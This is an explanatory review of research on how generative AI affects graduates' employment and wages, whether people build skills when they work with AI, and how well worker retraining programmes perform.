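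The gap in young people's employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI is 18 percentage points, and 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. If AI replaces what schools teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and 18 is the better figure, but 9 is better if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt the market for graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two figures as a range and say that their work does not estimate a causal effect.

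Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. In unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. According to LinkedIn profiles, 2021 and 2022 graduates entered exposed jobs at unusually low rates before the release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and once Frank and colleagues allow for exposed occupations responding differently to interest rates, AI exposure after ChatGPT's release adds almost no explanatory power. They also mention a correction of pandemic over-hiring and a tax change that made software developers costlier to employ, but they do not try to choose among these causes.

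The pandemic complicates comparisons that start in 2022. According to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), unemployment rose in spring 2020 by about 16 percentage points in the quarter of occupations least exposed to AI and by 5 in the most exposed quarter, and the two groups recovered at different speeds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations boomed in relative terms and then fell back. They calculate that 13 points of the roughly 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 reversed the boom, while the other 17 took young workers below their 2018–2019 position. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change it, though they concede that their pre-2020 measure of sensitivity may fit office work poorly.

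ChatGPT did not start the trouble, but AI may have prolonged it for the young. Frank and colleagues' unemployment records end in October 2025 and miss many new graduates, who often can't claim benefits. The payroll data run later but overrepresent large firms, and the pattern is much weaker in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees.

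However, unemployment figures would not show graduates settling for worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, measures college majors' exposure to AI by the jobs their graduates typically took before generative AI spread. For the most exposed graduates, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

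Frank and colleagues studied millions of course syllabuses and found that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that AI can do found jobs slightly faster, and earned slightly more if they entered highly exposed occupations. The Census paper seems to suggest avoiding exposed subjects, which is close to the opposite, but both findings can hold because Frank and colleagues compare people within the same broad field, while the Census paper compares majors. Computing graduates as a group might do worse than before while those with the most computing in their courses do better than the rest. Students also choose their own courses, so the better results may reflect who took those courses.

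Economists disagree about pay as well. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) reports that going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure lowers wages by 4.9% and starting wages by 10.8%, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead find fewer young people in work and no clear link between exposure and young people's starting pay. Their payroll records contain actual salaries but omit bonuses and equity, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The 10.8% figure is based on data from Revelio Labs. Frank and colleagues, who also use Revelio's salary data, note that the company estimates pay with a model and that they could not verify the estimates.

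### AI and the advantage of being educated

An experiment can avoid these timing problems by giving AI to some people and not to others. Early trials of ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023 found that weaker performers often gained the most, but these trials usually compared people within one profession. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished less than half of a post-secondary course or had never started one. Participants answered an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business's problem and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, worked with an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025.

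Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. AI raised their scores by 0.834 and the less educated group's by 1.242, which cut the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. In an unaided test immediately afterwards, less educated people who had used AI still trailed their more educated counterparts by 0.200. The assistant had supplied much of what education normally contributes to the task, but people had not acquired it themselves.

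The task took about twenty minutes and needed no specialist knowledge, so the result may not apply to professions in which workers have to notice when the AI is wrong. A narrower gap in output also does not guarantee a narrower gap in pay. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) argues from a theoretical model that if AI makes everyone's work look alike, employers will find it harder to judge applicants and will rely more on degrees. A degree could then become more valuable as a signal to employers even as the skills it teaches became less valuable. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it would fail if AI also made degrees much easier to obtain.

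### How the findings bear on the three views

The experiment comes closest to Korinek's view, since a machine replaced most of what schooling added to a piece of cognitive work. The wage and employment evidence fits Autor and Thompson better. Experienced workers have kept their jobs, and early experience seems to raise pay more in exposed occupations, which is consistent with judgement learnt through practice still being scarce. The hiring slowdown also fits their worry about junior staff, because it falls on the people who most need the practice. But the slowdown may partly explain why early experience seems to raise pay more. If firms now hire only the strongest beginners, those beginners' pay will rise faster with experience than beginners' pay did before, even if experience is worth no more.

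The evidence for Acemoglu and colleagues' model is mixed. They assume that AI supplies knowledge of particular cases, whereas Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that it supplies codified knowledge. A higher return to early experience fits the second assumption better, provided experience mostly teaches people about particular cases. Wages can't test Acemoglu and colleagues' larger claim about society's shared stock of knowledge. The losses among graduates of exposed majors resemble Peterson's problem, since many of them chose their subjects before the job market worsened.

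The premium need not keep falling to zero. It also narrowed between 1914 and 1950, and again in the 1970s, and recovered both times. At the pace of 2022 to 2026, it would take about 45 years to disappear, and most of the recent fall may be unrelated to AI. If Hassan and colleagues are right, AI could raise the premium for a while by creating a wave of new technologies that graduates learn first.

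The small effects so far are also weak evidence that later effects will be small. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' formula for the return to schooling, with θ fixed, a drop from 7.5 to 6.95 log points means machines have added only about 8% to the codified knowledge a worker brings. If machines came to supply ten times what the worker knows, the return would be about 0.7 log points. We can't tell from the 2022 to 2026 estimates how close AI will come to that level, or whether schools will by then be teaching something that machines don't supply.

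## Whether people can still build skills: learning with AI and retraining

People can do better work with AI without becoming more skilled, so researchers have to test them without it to find out whether they have learnt anything. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers solved logic puzzles in three rounds, and some could ask an AI for help in the second. Those volunteers scored higher with AI than they did alone in the third round. They still improved between the first round and the third, by 1.32 points when help was cheap, compared with 1.95 for people who never had AI, though the evidence for that gap is weak. People who do worse than a comparison group on an unaided test may therefore have gained less skill rather than lost any.

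### Three months with patent lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested this with practicing patent lawyers in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* These lawyers write claims, which define what a patent protects, and one careless word can narrow that protection. Park (2026) describes the design in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary. Eleven American law firms that draft patents for Google supplied 133 lawyers. Ninety were randomly assigned to receive an AI drafting assistant for their daily work, while the other 43 worked without generative AI for three months.

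| Task | Who could use AI | Finished (AI group / control group) | Effect of AI access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a patent, about day 10 | AI group | 70 / 35 | +0.34 |
| Draft a patent, about day 90 | AI group | 67 / 31 | +0.38 |
| Correct a faulty draft, about day 90 | Nobody | 62 / 29 | +0.32 |

In the unaided test, lawyers corrected a draft full of errors, possibly including words such as "must" and "essential" that needlessly limit a patent. Two attorneys from a separate firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

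Junior lawyers (less than seven years' experience) gained most when they drafted with AI. In the unaided test, senior lawyers who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, while juniors gained nothing on average. More juniors got strong scores and more got low ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*. Autor described AI as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

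The finding about juniors is much less certain than that phrase suggests, because only 24 juniors took the unaided test and just seven of them were in the control group. With groups of 7 and 17, the difference in mean scores has a standard error of about √(1/7 + 1/17), or 0.45 standard deviations. The experiment could easily have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' gain.

About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the unaided test. The rates were similar in the two groups (31% with AI and 33% without), so access to AI probably didn't drive people away, but those who stayed may not be typical. The preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers and had them correct drafts at both the start and the end. In the actual experiment they corrected drafts only at the end, so their starting skill is unknown, which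 matters because one group had only seven people.

Google supplied the tool, paid the direct costs and employed all six of Autor's coauthors, and its in-house lawyers helped write the grading criteria. Blind grading by outsiders protects against favouritism in the scores, but not in the choice of what to test. An AI system had written the faulty draft, so seniors in the AI group may have done well partly because they had spent three months correcting AI's writing, though that is still a useful skill if lawyers are going to supervise AI. The test also measured reviewing, which is close to what senior lawyers already do. No one had to draft a patent unaided at the end, so the experiment could not show whether juniors had become better or worse at doing so.

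### Why experiments on learning disagree

Experiments with older models often found that AI greatly improved people's work but that people learnt little. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave management consultants data science tasks outside their expertise in spring 2024. Half could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and the rest learnt to use websites such as Stack Overflow. On the coding task, consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 percentage points below professional data scientists, and those with it scored 14 points below. ChatGPT also raised scores by 20 points in statistics and 18 in prediction.

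When the consultants then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than the others. The ChatGPT users were worse at predicting which problems it could solve. About half of the 986 consultants finished the experiment. Each had about three hours for the tasks, which is very little time to learn data science.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a trial that Hamsa Bastani and coauthors ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their textbooks and notes. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without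 AI, but scored 17% lower on the test afterwards. Those with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as students without AI.

Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomised trial in which law students combined legal materials, applied the rules and revised their analysis. Students who used AI early on did better later, even when working without it, but using AI for revision carried risks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares recent experiments, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to AI raised their unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

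*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that using AI made people perform worse on their own afterward. In its first experiment, 354 people worked through fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5 for twelve problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They did worse on those three than people who had worked alone throughout. Across all the paper's trials, with 1,222 participants, unaided performance fell by about 0.42 standard deviations.

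Much of the difference in results probably comes from how much of the thinking people did themselves. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains went mainly to people who asked the AI to explain concepts. People who had it write for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In the trials with fractions and similar tasks, the harm was mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn. The Turkish trial is better evidence because the researchers decided who got hints. The hints prevented the harm but didn't produce a gain.

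Prior knowledge may matter too. A senior patent lawyer can judge an AI's suggestion and learn from it, and Schwarcz argues that legal training teaches students to probe and challenge answers. By contrast, most of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. But knowledge alone isn't enough, since most people who struggled with fractions after losing access to GPT-5 had presumably learnt them at school. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence* found that they also gave up more readily.

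The trials also differ in what the comparison group was doing. Students without a chatbot practised the kind of problem that came up in the test, so students with one lost some practice each time it solved a problem for them. Patent lawyers in both groups did their ordinary work for three months. For the senior lawyers, AI may have taken over routine drafting and left more time for difficult judgements.

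Most of these tests took place within minutes or days, so they provide little evidence about lasting skill. In Barcaui's trial of 120 people, those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. Those who adopted AI got higher marks for homework but lower ones in closed-book exams. The study was not randomised, and students whose marks were already falling may have been more likely to turn to AI. Still, the longer-term evidence on unrestricted use points towards harm.

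More capable AI could help or hinder learning, because it can explain things more clearly but also leaves less for the learner to do. Wiles and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-4 could not solve alone, so the consultants had to contribute something, yet they still retained little. With an AI system that can finish the whole task, learners don't need to think even that much, unless a teacher or employer restricts what it provides.

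### What retraining has achieved

A worker who loses a job to AI has to learn to do another, usually within months. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, examine whether AI-exposed workers can do this. The latest revision covers 1.9 million periods of training that the US government funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act between 2012 and 2024. It compares trainees with similar workers who asked for help but received only job search assistance.

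Training raised the earnings of people from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 by 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and partly to courses in skills that complement AI. The Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among the trainees' most common occupations; most were not lawyers or programmers.

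The first version of the study, from August 2025, was less encouraging about training people to work with AI. It covered 1.6 million periods of training up to 2023 and put the average gain for exposed workers at $1,470 a quarter. Those who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who took more general training. The gains also came from the most recent years, when labour markets were tightest, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). A firm that can't find experienced staff may risk hiring a retrained clerk, and a training certificate may help it choose. If AI put many people out of work at once, firms would have plenty of experienced applicants, and the certificate would matter less.

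*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), on Google DeepMind's site, is less favourable about the same programme. Using more than 23 million records, it finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Those who did well mostly did so through higher pay, which may have been recovery from an unusually bad period. Someone who normally earns $800 a week but enters the programme while earning $500 will appear to gain $300 just by getting back to normal. Hyman and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their comparison group was also looking for work. Unlike their study, the less favourable one measures exposure by how routine a job is, but a varied job can still be highly exposed to AI.

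Randomised trials produce much smaller estimates than Hyman and colleagues found. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises a review that the company published in August 2026, by independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic economist Maxim Massenkoff. Across 56 randomised American studies, offering someone a training place cost about $13,000 and raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. The government recovered more than half of its spending through taxes and lower benefit payments, and programmes roughly broke even overall.

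The $2,900 a quarter in Hyman and colleagues' study comes to $11,600 a year, more than eleven times the average effect in the trials. Part of the difference is that the trials average over everyone offered a place, including people who never enrolled. If only half enrolled, the effect on those who did would be about $2,000. The unusually tight labour market probably explains some of the rest. Motivation may also contribute, because people who choose months of training may differ, in ways the records don't capture, from those who only want help with a job search.

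A few programmes do much better than average. Roodman and Massenkoff find gains several times larger from sector programmes, which work with employers in a growing industry and place trainees directly into jobs there. One such programme, Year Up, combines classes and internships over about a year. RIETI's *Why is Sector-focused Training the Most Effective Reskilling Policy Initiative?* describes a government trial in which Year Up participants earned less than the comparison group during that year and consistently more afterwards.

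Attempts to copy these programmes have often failed. One reason may be that sector programmes commonly screen applicants for basic skills and motivation. Trials that randomly assign suitable applicants give a fair estimate of the effect on people like them, but not on people the programme would turn away. Good relationships with local employers are also hard to reproduce.

### Who could change jobs

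*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The Brookings version, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), lists what makes coping harder: low savings, advanced age, few local opportunities and narrow skills. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with a high average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, have high exposure and low capacity to adapt. They are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% are women.

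These figures show why exposure alone is a poor guide to who needs help. A well-paid analyst may be very exposed but have savings and broad experience, while a clerk with the same exposure score has neither. But the index describes occupations, not individuals, so it misses the analyst who is deep in debt. It also assumes that other jobs are available, since having the savings to search longer helps only if there is work to find.

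The index also points to a problem for retraining. People with little money can't easily accept lower pay for a year, as Year Up's participants did, and older workers have fewer years to recover the cost. The people who most need a new occupation may therefore be the least able to complete the training that works best, unless someone pays them while they study.

### Proposals for retraining

Roodman and Massenkoff recommend choosing a leading programme, expanding it quickly for a specific group of workers and measuring the results carefully. This suits the evidence, since the main doubt about sector programmes is whether they work outside the places that developed them. Clerks whose jobs are exposed to AI would be an obvious group to try. But a year of training and two years of earnings records would put the first useful results in about 2030, and by then AI may have changed which jobs are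 worth training for.

Others want governments to start before large job losses appear. Work Shift (2026) quotes an advocate who argues that if the shock is limited, "we have spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway". The average results support this, because a programme that breaks even costs society little if it turns out to be unnecessary. Hyman and colleagues' results also favour starting early, because training has the highest returns while employers are still short of workers. However, one average-priced training place for each of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers would cost about $79 billion, and if the gains were only average, each worker would earn about $1,000 more a year. Early spending would therefore give workers only weak protection against a large shock.

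Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) calls on employers to retrain and redeploy people as their roles change and redesign early-career jobs around AI. An employer knows which job it is training someone for, which is also the main strength of sector programmes. But firms have little reason to train people for jobs elsewhere, and a firm that replaces its clerks with AI may have no other work for them. In the patent experiment, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts without clearly making them better lawyers, so redesigned junior jobs would need time for practice without AI, and unaided tests to check that the practice works.

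### When the next job is automated too

Retraining pays only if the new job lasts long enough to repay the cost. Suppose training raises earnings by g dollars a year, and each year there is a probability h that automation ends the gain. Ignoring interest and retirement, the expected total is

V = g / h

With g at $1,000 and h at 5%, the gain lasts 20 years on average and V is $20,000, which exceeds the $13,000 cost. With h at 20%, the gain lasts five years on average and V drops to $5,000. The average programme loses money once h passes about 8%. A sector programme that added $4,000 a year would still be worth $20,000 with h at 20%, so better programmes can remain worthwhile under faster automation, up to a point. Repeated retraining doesn't solve the problem, because each new course costs as much as the last and has fewer years to pay off.

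Wages in the occupation a worker retrains for could fall even if AI never automates it. A few clerks becoming electricians hardly affects electricians' pay, but if AI displaces clerks, customer service staff and junior programmers at the same time, they will compete for the remaining jobs and could push wages down. Trials of small retraining programmes don't measure this effect. They can also overstate the benefits of retraining, because a trainee may get a job that another applicant would have had, leaving total employment unchanged.

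The routes out of exposed work that have succeeded so far depend on AI affecting some jobs less than others. Hyman and colleagues' trainees gained mainly by moving to less exposed work, and the least exposed people in their data were manual workers such as movers, packagers and drivers of industrial trucks. Capable robots would leave far fewer of these routes. According to Anthropic's framework, if AI can replace people in most kinds of work, then training them and helping them find and move to new jobs may not be enough to keep everyone employed, and governments would have to consider the pace of AI deployment. A slower rollout would reduce h, which training cannot do.
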